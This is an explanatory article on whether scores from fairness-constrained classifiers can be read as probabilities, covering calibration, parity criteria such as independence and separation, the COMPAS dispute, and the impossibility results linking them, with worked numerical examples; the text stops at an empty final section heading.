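# Predicted probabilities from fairness-constrained classifiers: what they mean and whether they can be trusted

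## Predicted probabilities, decisions and parity constraints

A probabilistic classifier is a statistical model that takes in facts about a person and returns a number between 0 and 1, which its users read as the chance of some yes-or-no outcome. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will default on a loan, and American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will commit a new offence. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have developed many ways to make these models treat social groups alike, often by requiring equality between groups during training. A model trained this way still produces numbers between 0 and 1, but whether they can still be read as chances depends on what an ordinary classifier estimates and how people turn its estimates into decisions.

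### Scores, risks and decisions

Let X stand for the features the model receives about a person (age, income, number of past arrests) and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if it occurs and Y = 0 if it does not. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, define the true risk function as

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

which is the share of people with features x for whom the outcome occurs. Risk in this sense is always relative to a set of features. If a bank adds income to a model that had only postcodes, people who shared one risk now have several, and both risk functions are correct for the information they use.

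The score s(x) is the model's output, which may be close to r(x) or far from it. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs. It equals the average of r(x) over the group if group membership adds no predictive information beyond the features. In that case, two groups with different base rates must have different distributions of risk, whichever features the modeller picks.

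A score is a prediction, but deciding whether to refuse a loan or detain a defendant also requires judging how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that detaining a defendant does harm c, and that it prevents a harm of size b if the defendant would otherwise have committed a crime. The expected gain from detention is b · r(x) − c, which is positive exactly when r(x) exceeds c/b, so the best rule is to detain defendants above that threshold and release those below it. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's illustration, the threshold is 50% if the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of a detention, and 25% if it is four times the harm.

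A judge, a lender or a legislature sets the weight given to each kind of error, and these weights can change without any change in the estimates. The decision rule compares the score with a ratio of these weights, so the score must be on the probability scale. A score that ranks everyone correctly but equals 0.8 for people whose risk is 40% will put many of them on the wrong side of the threshold.

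### Why ordinary training leads to the risk function

Nobody observes r(x). Training data contain features and outcomes, and each outcome is a plain 0 or 1, so it is not obvious that a model fitted to them should return probabilities at all. The reason lies in the loss function, the penalty that training minimises. The two standard choices are squared error, (s − y)², and log loss, which is −log s when the outcome occurs and −log(1 − s) when it does not. Take everyone with the same features x, write r for their risk, and let s be the one score that they all receive. Their expected loss is:

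Squared error: r(1 − s)² + (1 − r)s² = (s − r)² + r(1 − r)

Log loss: −r log s − (1 − r) log(1 − s), whose slope in s is (s − r) / [s(1 − s)]

In the first line, only (s − r)² depends on the score, and it reaches its minimum of zero at s = r. In the second, the slope is negative below r and positive above it, so the minimum is also at s = r. For people with a 20% risk, the expected squared error is 0.16 at a score of 0.2 and 0.20 at a score of 0.4. The 0.16 comes from the uncertainty of the outcome itself, so no choice of score can remove it.

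Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) informally describes such a loss as one that encourages forecasters to announce the probability they really hold. Many reasonable-looking losses lack this property. With absolute error, |s − y|, the best score is 0 for people with a 20% risk and 1 for people with a 60% risk, so a model trained that way would output guesses at the outcome rather than probabilities.

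The derivation works at each x separately, so a model flexible enough to fit its own score at every x minimises the total loss by matching r(x) everywhere. Real training only approximates this. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, points out that the number of possible feature combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so no dataset has enough people with each combination, and a learning algorithm has to rely on similar cases. Still, r(x) is the target of unconstrained estimation, which means fitting a model only to predict the recorded outcome as well as possible. Because the target depends on which outcome is recorded, a model trained on arrests estimates the risk of arrest.

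### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each. The model uses one feature, which is either low or high. In both groups, people with the low value have a 20% risk and people with the high value have a 60% risk. The groups differ only in how many members have the high value. We assume that training has succeeded completely, so every score equals the true risk, and that the institution flags everyone whose score exceeds 0.5.

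Two error measures describe the result. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome who are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| People with a 60% risk | 500 | 200 |
| People for whom the outcome occurs | 400 | 280 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
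| Flagged at threshold 0.5 | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| True positive rate | 300 of 400 (75%) | 120 of 280 (42.9%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33.3%) | 80 of 720 (11.1%) |

In group A, the rule flags 500 people, and the outcome occurs for 60% of them, which is 300. It also occurs for 100 of the 500 people below the threshold, so the rule catches 300 of 400 cases. In group B, it catches 120 of 280. The false positive rates differ by a larger factor. Among people for whom the outcome never occurs, those in A are three times as likely to be flagged as those in B. These gaps arise even though every score in the table is exactly right and everyone faces the same threshold.

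### Infra-marginality

The gaps come from how error rates are calculated. With accurate scores, a group's false positive rate is the sum of 1 − r(x) over its flagged members, divided by the sum of 1 − r(x) over all its members. The true positive rate is the same fraction with r(x) in place of 1 − r(x). Once the threshold is fixed, both rates depend only on how risk is distributed within the group. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold, where one can check whether borderline people from both groups face the same standard. Error rates also include people far from the threshold, whose treatment was never in doubt.

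Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, credit Ayres (2002) with the first detailed discussion of this problem and illustrate it with police searches of cars. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search every driver whose chance is above 10%, regardless of race, they will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. An observer who saw only those success rates would suspect that officers applied a lower threshold to black drivers.

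Search and success rates can even suggest that the wrong group faces the lower search threshold. Simoiu and colleagues construct two hypothetical situations with identical search and success rates. In both, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" ones, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. But red drivers face the lower threshold in one situation (30% against 35%), and blue drivers do in the other (25% against 30%).

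The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* credits a dispute over gaps of this kind with jump-starting the field. The dispute concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black and 23% of white defendants had scored above "low". The tool's developer answered that predictive values were the right test. Of the defendants who scored above "low", 63% of the black and 59% of the white ones reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later found a data-processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the disputed false positive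 and false negative rates.

Both sides' figures can hold at once. In the worked example the outcome occurs for 60% of flagged people in either group, while the false positive rates differ threefold. (Why such measures conflict in general is a matter for a later section.)

Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted their own model of arrests for violent offences to the Broward data. The base rates were 21% for black defendants and 12% for white defendants, and the false positive rate was again much higher for black defendants. However, the features predicted about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, and guessing would give 0.5.

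One of the better arguments for watching error rates comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro, who argued that requiring equal rates gives institutions a reason to collect better information on the group that suffers more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel instead made the predictions for black defendants worse, by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score, while holding the threshold at 25%. This lowered the false positive rate for black defendants, which matched the rate for white defendants once the AUC for black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. At least in this dataset, then, an institution could meet the requirement by discarding information.

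A gap in error rates can also come from poor estimates for one group or a harsher threshold for it. *Classification* defends attention to error rates because they show who bears the burden of misclassification. In the worked example, that burden falls more heavily on group A even though the estimates are good. But because of infra-marginality, unequal error rates alone don't establish that scores are inaccurate or that a double standard was applied.

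### Independence and separation

A parity constraint requires some statistic of the scores or decisions to be equal across groups. Two such constraints matter most for what follows. S denotes the score, D the decision (1 for a flag) and G the group.

Independence requires the scores to have the same distribution in every group, written S ⊥ G, or P(S ≤ t | G = A) = P(S ≤ t | G = B) for every t. For decisions, it requires equal flagging rates, P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B), and is often called demographic parity.

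Separation requires the same distribution of scores in every group among people with the same outcome: S ⊥ G | Y. For decisions this becomes two equations,

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1,

which are equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced this criterion as equalized odds, along with a weaker version, equal opportunity, that asks only for equal true positive rates. In practice modellers often allow some slack, such as a gap of a few percentage points.

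The worked example violates both constraints. Independence fails because the rule flags 50% of A and 20% of B, and separation fails because both error measures differ between the groups. Even a perfect predictor would violate independence, since it would flag 400 people in A and 280 in B. Hardt and colleagues made this objection to demographic parity, and added that an institution can satisfy it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other in equal proportions. A perfect predictor would satisfy separation, but when prediction is imperfect, the most accurate scores generally violate it too.

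The best possible scores can still satisfy separation under some causal structures, which Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) identified in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. If an outcome is more common in one group but its signs look the same in everyone who has it, as with a disease that causes identical symptoms in both groups, any score computed from the signs alone satisfies separation. In the worked example, by contrast, the feature determines the risk, and the groups differ in how common the feature is. Among people for whom the outcome occurs, 75% in A and 42.9% in B have the high value, so the distribution of an accurate score among these people must differ between the groups.

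### Where one can intervene

A modeller can impose such a constraint at four points between the records and the decision. The first is the data, where the modeller can reweight or alter the training records, or transform the features until they carry no information about the group. The second is the training objective, where constrained training adds the parity requirement to the loss, either as a hard limit or as a penalty on the gap between groups. The third is the stored scores, which the modeller can transform without changing the trained model. Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019) do this by computing new scores that meet the constraint with the least log loss relative to the old ones. The fourth is the decision rule, where decision-time adjustment keeps the scores but changes how the institution acts on them, for instance through the group-specific thresholds, sometimes randomized, that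 Hardt and colleagues derive.

Most work has focused on the training stage. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveys 341 publications, of which 212 intervene during training, 123 in the data and 56 after training, with some counted more than once. Surveys usually group changes to scores and changes to thresholds together as "post-processing", but the two have quite different effects on what the scores mean. If the institution lowers the threshold for group B to 0.15, it flags everyone in that group, and the 800 low-risk people in it keep their stored score of 0.2, which still matches their risk. If it instead raises those 800 people's stored scores to 0.55, it flags the same people, but the stored scores overstate their risk by 35 percentage points.

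## What calibration requires and what a calibrated number says about a person

Anyone with records of the outcomes can check whether scores are right on average. If an institution has raised 800 people's scores from 0.2 to 0.55, someone who counts their outcomes will find about 160 cases, not the 440 that the raised scores implied. This count tests calibration, an idea that forecasters used long before anyone applied it to fairness. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 10% of the days when she announces a 10% chance, on 85% of the days when she announces 85%, and so on for every number she uses. Writers on fairness use the same word for several requirements, some much stricter than others.

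### Calibration, sufficiency and multicalibration

A score is calibrated overall if, for every value s that the model gives out,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

Calibration within groups requires the same thing in each group g separately:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s.

Errors in different groups can cancel in the overall count, so a score can be calibrated overall and wrong for every group. In the running example, the outcome occurs for 680 of the 2,000 people. A model that gave everyone 0.34 would be calibrated overall, but it would understate group A's rate of 40% and overstate group B's rate of 28%.

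Sufficiency requires only that the outcome be independent of the group given the score, written Y ⊥ G | S, or

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B).

Nothing in this equation ties the shared rate to s. Suppose the model gives 0.3 to everyone with the low feature value and 0.8 to everyone with the high value:

| Score | Outcomes in group A | Outcomes in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
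| 0.8 | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

The scores satisfy sufficiency, because learning someone's group would not change the prediction, but they are not calibrated, because they are too high by 10 and 20 percentage points. An institution with a threshold of 0.7 would flag 700 people whose risk is only 60%.

Replacing 0.3 with 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.6 in both groups corrects these scores. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan therefore treat the two notions as essentially equivalent. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, disagrees and points out that uniform overconfidence may itself be unfair. If only half of the people with a score of 0.8 in each group reoffend, no group fares worse than another, but the assessor has judged all of these people too harshly.

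The terminology is confusing. Stewart calls sufficiency "predictive equity", others call it "weak calibration", and Corbett-Davies and Goel define calibration as sufficiency. When *Reevaluating COMPAS* describes the tool as weakly calibrated, this can only mean sufficiency, because the tool's scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities.

Multicalibration extends the requirement to a large collection of overlapping groups, such as women, people under 25, women under 25 and the residents of each postcode. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, state it as a condition on every class C in the collection:

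| E[s(X) | X ∈ C] − P(Y = 1 | X ∈ C) | ≤ ε.

In each class, the average score must be within a tolerance ε of the outcome rate. Some classes can be defined using the model's own output, such as "women whose score is 0.2", so the condition can apply to individual score values.

### Measuring calibration

Since few people share exactly the same score, an analyst usually sorts a group's members by score, divides them into bins (often ten) and plots the outcome rate in each bin against the average score. The resulting reliability curve lies on the diagonal if the scores are calibrated. Where it runs below the diagonal, the scores are too high. To get a single number, the analyst averages the vertical distances, weighting each bin b by its share of the group's n members:

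binned error = Σ (n_b / n) · | average score in b − outcome rate in b |.

Wide bins can hide errors, because scores that are too high at one end of a bin and too low at the other may look right on average.

To check calibration without bins, the analyst can fit a regression separately in each group, in which the log-odds of the outcome equal a + b times the log-odds of the score. Calibrated scores give a = 0 and b = 1. A slope below 1 indicates scores that are too extreme, and different intercepts in two groups suggest that the same score corresponds to different rates. Because a regression uses all of a group's data at once, its estimates are steadier than those from bins, but it detects only shifts and stretches of the scores and can miss an error confined to the middle of the range. Anne Cleary made a similar comparison in the 1960s, using the regression lines between test scores and later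 outcomes for different groups of students.

All these measures become unreliable in small groups. If the true rate in a bin is 60%, the observed rate will fall within about 2 percentage points of it in 95% of samples of 2,000 people. The margin grows to about 7 points with 200 people and about 21 with 20. Chance deviations in either direction also add to the binned error, so a perfectly calibrated score of 0.6 will show an average error of about 3 points in bins of 200 people and about 9 points in bins of 20. A minority can therefore look worse calibrated than the majority just because it is smaller. It is just as easy to miss a real difference, because wide margins around both groups' curves can overlap even when the true rates differ a lot. Checking ten bins in each of eight groups also means making 80 comparisons, and about four of them will fall outside their 95% margins by chance.

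### Why unconstrained estimation tends towards calibration

The true risk function is calibrated within any group that the features identify, so a model that comes close to it should be nearly calibrated too. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, worked out how close. Their benchmark is the risk given both the features and the group, r(x, g) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = g). Let L(s) be the expected loss of the learned score and L* the expected loss of the benchmark. The difference L(s) − L* is the excess loss. The calibration gap is the average, over people, of the distance between a person's score and the outcome rate among members of the same group with that score. The sufficiency gap is the corresponding average of the distance between that rate and the rate among everyone with the score. For a broad family of losses, which includes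 squared error and log loss, both gaps obey

gap ≤ 4 √( (L(s) − L*) / κ ),

where κ is a constant that depends on the loss and equals 1 for squared error. For the members of one group g, the bound is

gap in g ≤ 2 √( (L(s) − L*) / (P(G = g) · κ) ).

We can see where the square root comes from in the case of squared error, where the excess loss is exactly the average of (s − r)², with s the score and r the benchmark risk. Members of a group who share a score have an outcome rate equal to their average r, so the calibration gap is at most the average distance between s and r. An average distance is never larger than the square root of the average squared distance, so the gap is at most the square root of the excess loss, without the factor of 4 in the general theorem. For example, an excess loss of 0.01 limits the calibration gap to 0.1.

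Small groups get much weaker protection. If a group makes up 4% of the population, the same excess loss of 0.01 could fall entirely on its members. Their average squared distance would then be 0.25, so their scores could be off by 50 percentage points.

Excess squared error has three sources: a limited number of training examples, a class of models too rigid to follow the true risk, and information about the outcome that group membership provides but the features do not. More data and a more flexible model reduce only the first two. Suppose that, among people with the same criminal record, 50% of men and 30% of women reoffend, and that the model does not receive sex. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the best available score is 0.4, which is 10 percentage points too low for men and 10 too high for women, however many records the model is trained on. Corbett-Davies and Goel report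 that women typically commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar histories, and that Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions turned to gender-specific tools for this reason.

Liu and colleagues also proved that the square root cannot be improved in general. For some prediction problems, n training examples reduce the excess loss to order 1/n, but the gaps remain of order 1/√n for any learning algorithm. If the smallest group is a share p of the population, the gaps are of order 1/√(pn), which is ten times as large for a group of 1%.

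Their experiments used logistic regression on two datasets: census records of 48,842 people, used to predict whether income exceeded $50,000, and the Broward County records of 7,214 defendants. On the census data, the 95% intervals for men and women, and for different races, overlapped in every tenth of the score range, with or without the group attribute among the features. The intervals also mostly overlapped for groups by age, education, type of employer and hours worked, and for combinations of race and gender. For the smaller groups, overlap is weak evidence, for the reasons above. Changes in the sufficiency gap are stronger evidence. The gap shrank as the training set grew and widened when the researchers removed features or restricted the model's weights, as the theorem predicts.

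Ordinary training therefore often produces approximate calibration even when an institution doesn't aim for it. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an adequate standard of fairness only for someone who already expects training without fairness constraints to be fair.

### How little calibration demands

A model can be calibrated within groups even if its scores contain almost no information about the individuals in them. For example, a model that scores everyone at their group's base rate, 0.40 in group A and 0.28 in group B, is exactly calibrated within each group. An institution with a threshold of 0.35 would flag all 1,000 members of A, half of whom have a 20% risk, and nobody in B, where 200 people have a 60% risk. Stewart remarks that an innocent person in the high-rate group has grounds for complaint.

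A modeller can discard any amount of information this way and keep the scores calibrated within groups. She can sort each group's members into pools by whichever features she likes and give everyone in a pool that pool's outcome rate. Squared error is higher when information is discarded. In group A it is 0.20 for the accurate scores and 0.24 for the base rate, and in group B it is 0.176 and about 0.202. Both versions pass calibration tests perfectly because those tests compare scores only with average outcomes.

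Corbett-Davies and Goel connect this weakness with redlining, the illegal practice of denying people loans because of their neighbourhood. Suppose a bank refuses applicants whose risk of default is above 20%. In one neighbourhood, 60% of applicants have a 5% risk and 40% have a 55% risk, so the average is 25%. The bank ignores income and credit history, gives everyone there a score of 0.25, and refuses them all. If minority and majority applicants in the neighbourhood default at the same rate, the score is calibrated for both. But if minority applicants mostly live in such neighbourhoods, the bank refuses most of them, including many whose risk is only 5%. A bank could do this deliberately, and an inexperienced modeller could do it by forgetting a useful predictor.

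Checking calibration by income instead of race could expose the pooling, because well-paid applicants with a score of 0.25 would default far less than 25% of the time. How far calibration justifies trusting a score therefore depends on which groups someone has checked.

### Hedden on evidential import

Many philosophers and computer scientists nevertheless regard calibration within groups as the strongest candidate for a statistical requirement of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, reached this view partly by ruling out other criteria. He imagined people who each receive a coin labeled with its bias and are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label, reports the bias as the chance of heads, and predicts heads if that chance exceeds 0.5. The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other method can predict better, so it is hard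 to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

Room A has 12 people with coins of bias 0.75 and 8 with coins of bias 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins of bias 0.6 and 10 with coins of bias 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their biases imply, each room has ten heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the algorithm misses 10% of heads in A and 40% in B. Hedden examined eleven criteria from the literature, and ten of them fail in this case. The remaining one, calibration within groups, holds because the set-up guarantees it.

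Ruling out the other ten criteria shows that they are not necessary for fairness, but it gives no reason to think that calibration is. Hedden argues for that separately. He reasons that if a score is not calibrated within groups, the same number is different evidence about members of different groups. To form a reasonable belief about a person with a score of 0.6, someone would have to ask which group the person belongs to. That seems to be treating people differently because of their group. Hedden concedes in a note that this argument may support only sufficiency, and that the match between score and rate may be a matter of accuracy rather than fairness.

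Suppose the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a bias of 0.1 and every coin in room B has a bias of 0.3. Then only scores that depend on the room are calibrated. Hedden also accepts this awkward consequence. If he had to choose between calibration and blindness to group membership, he would be inclined to give up blindness.

### Eva and base-rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva doubts that calibration is necessary, and in 2022 proposed a condition on averages in its place. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, define base-rate tracking as

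(average score in A) − (base rate in A) = (average score in B) − (base rate in B).

Base-rate tracking rests on the idea that a difference between two groups' average scores should match the difference in how often the outcome occurs in them. Calibration within groups guarantees this. A group's base rate is the average of the outcome rates at each score, weighted by how many members have that score. If every outcome rate equals its score, the base rate equals the average score, so the difference between them is zero in both groups. But base-rate tracking does not guarantee calibration within groups. If the base rates are 2/3 and 1/3, and everyone in the first group receives a score of 5/6 while everyone in the second receives 1/2, both averages are too high by 1/6, so base-rate tracking holds even though neither score matches its group's outcome rate.

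Sufficiency does not guarantee this. With the earlier table's scores of 0.3 and 0.8, the average score is 0.55 in group A, 15 points above its base rate, and 0.40 in group B, 12 points above. The same inflated scale does slightly more harm to the group with more high-risk members, a difference that violates base-rate tracking but not sufficiency.

But base-rate tracking constrains only average scores. A modeller could give group A's low-risk half 0.6 and its high-risk half 0.2, leave group B's accurate scores alone, and still satisfy the criterion, because A's average would remain 0.40. Eva offers it only as a necessary condition for fairness, and even that is open to dispute. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of airport screening, fairness seems to require the same check for everybody, although some passengers pose more risk than others.

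Eva argues against calibration with an example in which a car insurance algorithm scores young and old drivers by their credit history. A score of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 3.75% for young drivers and 2.5% for old ones, so it overstates old drivers' risk more. At a score of 10%, the error favours old drivers instead, and the two errors offset each other. Eva concludes that the algorithm is uncalibrated but unfair to neither age group. An old driver with good credit may still object, because the offsetting error benefits other old drivers.

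### Hu and the reference class problem

Hu (2024) raises that last objection in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, which mainly disputes the claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. A person belongs to many groups, and the outcome rate among people with her score can differ from one group to the next. Philosophers call the question of which rate to use for an individual the reference class problem. It goes back to John Venn in the nineteenth century and Hans Reichenbach in the twentieth.

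Hu illustrates it with people who all have a score of 8 out of 10. The cells of this table contain equal numbers of people and give the share for whom the outcome occurs:

| Race and age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, 20 | 90% | 70% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% |

Every row averages 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. Emily, a white woman of 20, has an 80% chance when grouped by race or by age, 67.5% when grouped by sex, and 70% when grouped by all three. Calibration by race doesn't determine which of these numbers is right for Emily, so it can't guarantee that her score of 8 means the same as a black 35-year-old man's score of 8.

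Calibration by sex gives a guarantee that holds on average. A woman and a man drawn at random from those with the same score would have the same chance of the outcome. Hu accepts this but finds it "cold comfort" to the people concerned, none of whom is the average member of a group. She also argues that solving the reference class problem would not rescue the claim about individuals, because anyone who knew the right class for each person could look up the rate in that class directly and would not need an assurance about calibration.

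These arguments refute the strong claim that calibration within a pair of groups determines what a score means for an individual. They don't refute the weaker claim that if a score is calibrated by race, a decision-maker who knows only the score has no reason to revise her estimate when she learns the person's race. If the score isn't calibrated by race, she does have a reason, and the modeller has found an error worth correcting. Hu herself allows that calibration can be used as a diagnostic in this way.

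### Whether multicalibration answers Hu

An obvious response to Emily's case is to calibrate by sex as well, and then by every other grouping that might matter. Stewart proved that calibrating on the smallest intersections also calibrates the larger groups, but calibrating on the larger groups does not guarantee calibration on the intersections. He connects this to *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five black women alleged discrimination in the company's layoffs. The court would hear a claim of race discrimination or of sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two.

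The standard method for achieving multicalibration starts from any model and searches the chosen collection for a class whose average score differs from its outcome rate by more than the tolerance. It then shifts the scores in that class by the difference. If the class is a share μ of the population and the difference is d, the shift lowers the overall squared error by μd². For a class of 10% and a difference of 5 points, that is 0.00025. Squared error always lies between 0 and 1, so if every correction is at least this large, the search ends after at most 4,000 of them. The number of records required grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so checking many classes takes few additional records. It also grows as the rarest class gets rarer, which is the main limit on how narrow the classes can be. An insurer could not compare Alice only with people identical to her in every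 respect, because there are none.

Hu replies that multicalibration comes closer to a solution but doesn't reach one, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all groups. For any imperfect predictor, one can define the group of people on whom it errs. Stewart proved an approximate version of this. In a finite population, a score that is within ε of calibration for every possible group must also be within ε of the actual outcome, 0 or 1, for every person. This is because each person counts as a group of one, for which a score of 0.6 would be off by at least 0.4.

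Both results depend on allowing arbitrary groups, such as the people a model will get wrong, even though nobody can identify them before the outcomes occur. If groups can be defined only by the features the model receives, the true risk function r(x) is calibrated for all of them, although it is far from a perfect predictor. The outcome rate at each x is r(x), and pooling people with the same risk does not change it. In Hu's table, a model that used race, age and sex would give Emily 0.7, and no group defined by those three features would show that number to be miscalibrated.

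The remaining problem is the choice of features. If someone then learns that Emily has a disability, she belongs to a new class that may have a different rate, and calibration on the old features gives no information about that rate.

Roth and Tolbert concede that statistics cannot settle the probability of a single case, but they argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes predictions about many people. Suppose two models pass every check so far, but for 1,000 people one predicts 0.3 and the other 0.5. Their actual outcome rate cannot match both predictions, so at least one model is off by 10 points or more for that group, and the modeller can correct it. Each correction lowers the squared error, and repeating the process leads to two models that rarely disagree. Roth and Tolbert roughly estimate that about 34,000 records would be enough to bring two reasonably good models within 5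 points of each other for 95% of people.

This is a good answer to the worry that equally well-supported models could assign very different scores to many people. But Emily may be among the remaining 5%, so it doesn't resolve her case. Agreement between two models also doesn't protect against error if both lack the same important feature. In the redlining case, the correction would begin only once someone supplied income data, either as a class to check or through a rival model.

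### What a calibrated 0.6 means for one person

In the running example, 700 people have an accurate score of 0.6, and the outcome occurs for 420 of them. Calibration within groups also requires the share to be 60% in both A and B. For someone who knows a person's score and group but nothing else relevant, 60% is the sensible degree of belief that the outcome will occur, and the right number to compare with a threshold.

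The 700 people who score 0.6 can still have different chances once more is known about them. Suppose half of them have a steady job, a fact missing from the model's data, and the outcome occurs for 30% of this half and 90% of the other. The score is still calibrated because the outcome occurs for 60% of the whole group. But an institution with a threshold of 0.5 flags all 700. If it had known about the jobs, it would have left the 350 people with steady jobs alone.

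One person's outcome also cannot show that the score was wrong, since a calibrated 0.6 implies that the outcome never occurs for 280 of the 700. To contest the score, a person needs a fact that sets her apart from the others who received it, and evidence that people who share that fact have a different rate. Even a calibrated score is open to this challenge, because it can be right about 700 people on average and still leave out something that matters for one of them.

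## Why equal scores or equal error rates conflict with calibration

Calibration within groups is a weak requirement, but it still conflicts with parity constraints when the groups' base rates differ. In that case, a score that satisfies independence cannot be calibrated in every group, and a score that satisfies separation can be only if the model predicts every outcome correctly. Both proofs use only averages and can be checked with the numbers in the running example.

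### Equal average scores

Calibration within groups guarantees base-rate tracking because calibrated scores average to their group's base rate. In the running example, the average score must be 0.40 in group A and 0.28 in group B.

Independence gives both groups the same distribution of scores and therefore the same average, m, which cannot equal both 0.40 and 0.28. The size of the unavoidable error follows from

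|0.40 − m| + |0.28 − m| ≥ 0.12,

because the distances from any number to two points add up to at least the distance between the points. At least one group's average score is therefore wrong by 0.06 or more, which is half the base-rate gap. Setting m = 0.34 splits the error evenly, so the scores understate A's rate by 6 percentage points and overstate B's by 6. Setting m = 0.40 gets A right and overstates B's rate by 12.

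*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the result to average scores that are only approximately equal. If the base rates differ by 12 points and the average scores by at most 4, the errors in the two averages add up to at least 8 points, so at least one group's average is off by 4 or more. The paper also proves that independence, which requires the same distribution of scores in both groups, conflicts with sufficiency, which requires only that a score of s correspond to the same outcome rate f(s) in both groups. Under sufficiency, the average of f(s) over each group must equal that group's base rate, but under independence this average is the same for both groups, and their base rates differ. So no single way of converting scores to probabilities can make them calibrated in both groups, and anyone who wants to read the scores as probabilities has to know which group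 a person belongs to.

### Equal average scores among people with the same outcome

Separation lets the groups' overall score distributions differ, so showing that it conflicts with calibration requires another argument. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives one that assumes only a weaker condition than separation. Let x be the average score of people for whom the outcome does not occur, and y the average score of people for whom it does. The condition is that x is the same in both groups, and so is y.

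In a group with base rate b, the overall average score is (1 − b)x + by. Calibration makes this equal to b, so

x(1 − b) = b(1 − y).

If y is below 1, we can divide to get x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b). If the groups share x and y, the left side is the same in both, but the right side is 0.40/0.60 = 0.667 in A and 0.28/0.72 = 0.389 in B. The groups can therefore share x and y only if y = 1, which forces x = 0. Since scores range from 0 to 1, everyone with the outcome must then score exactly 1 and everyone without it exactly 0.

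The accurate scores in the running example give these values:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the outcome (x) | 0.333 | 0.244 |
| Average score with the outcome (y) | 0.500 | 0.371 |
| x(1 − b) | 0.200 | 0.176 |
| b(1 − y) | 0.200 | 0.176 |

The last two rows are also the groups' average squared errors. Among people with a calibrated score of s, the average squared error is s(1 − s), and these people add the same amount to x(1 − b) because a share 1 − s of them lack the outcome. So in a calibrated group, x and y are both proportional to the average squared error. Equalizing x would require group B's squared error to be 0.72/0.60 = 1.2 times A's, while equalizing y would require it to be 0.28/0.40 = 0.7 times A's. x and y can both be equal across the groups only if the squared error is zero in both.

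Equal base rates remove this obstacle because an institution can give everyone the shared base rate as their score. But accurate scores may still violate the condition. In Hedden's coin example, both rooms have a base rate of 50%, but the average score of the coins that land heads is 0.69 in one room and 0.52 in the other.

The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to a judge's private estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. At least one of three things must be true: the test's estimates are skewed for at least one sex, non-carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than non-carriers of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other.

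Independence and separation also conflict with each other when base rates differ. Let b be a group's base rate, and let x and y be the average scores of its members without and with the outcome. The group's overall average score is then (1 − b)x + by. Separation requires both groups to have the same x and y, and independence requires them to have the same overall average. If b differs between the groups, both conditions can hold only if x = y, which means that people with the outcome score no higher on average than people without it.

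### Equal error rates for decisions

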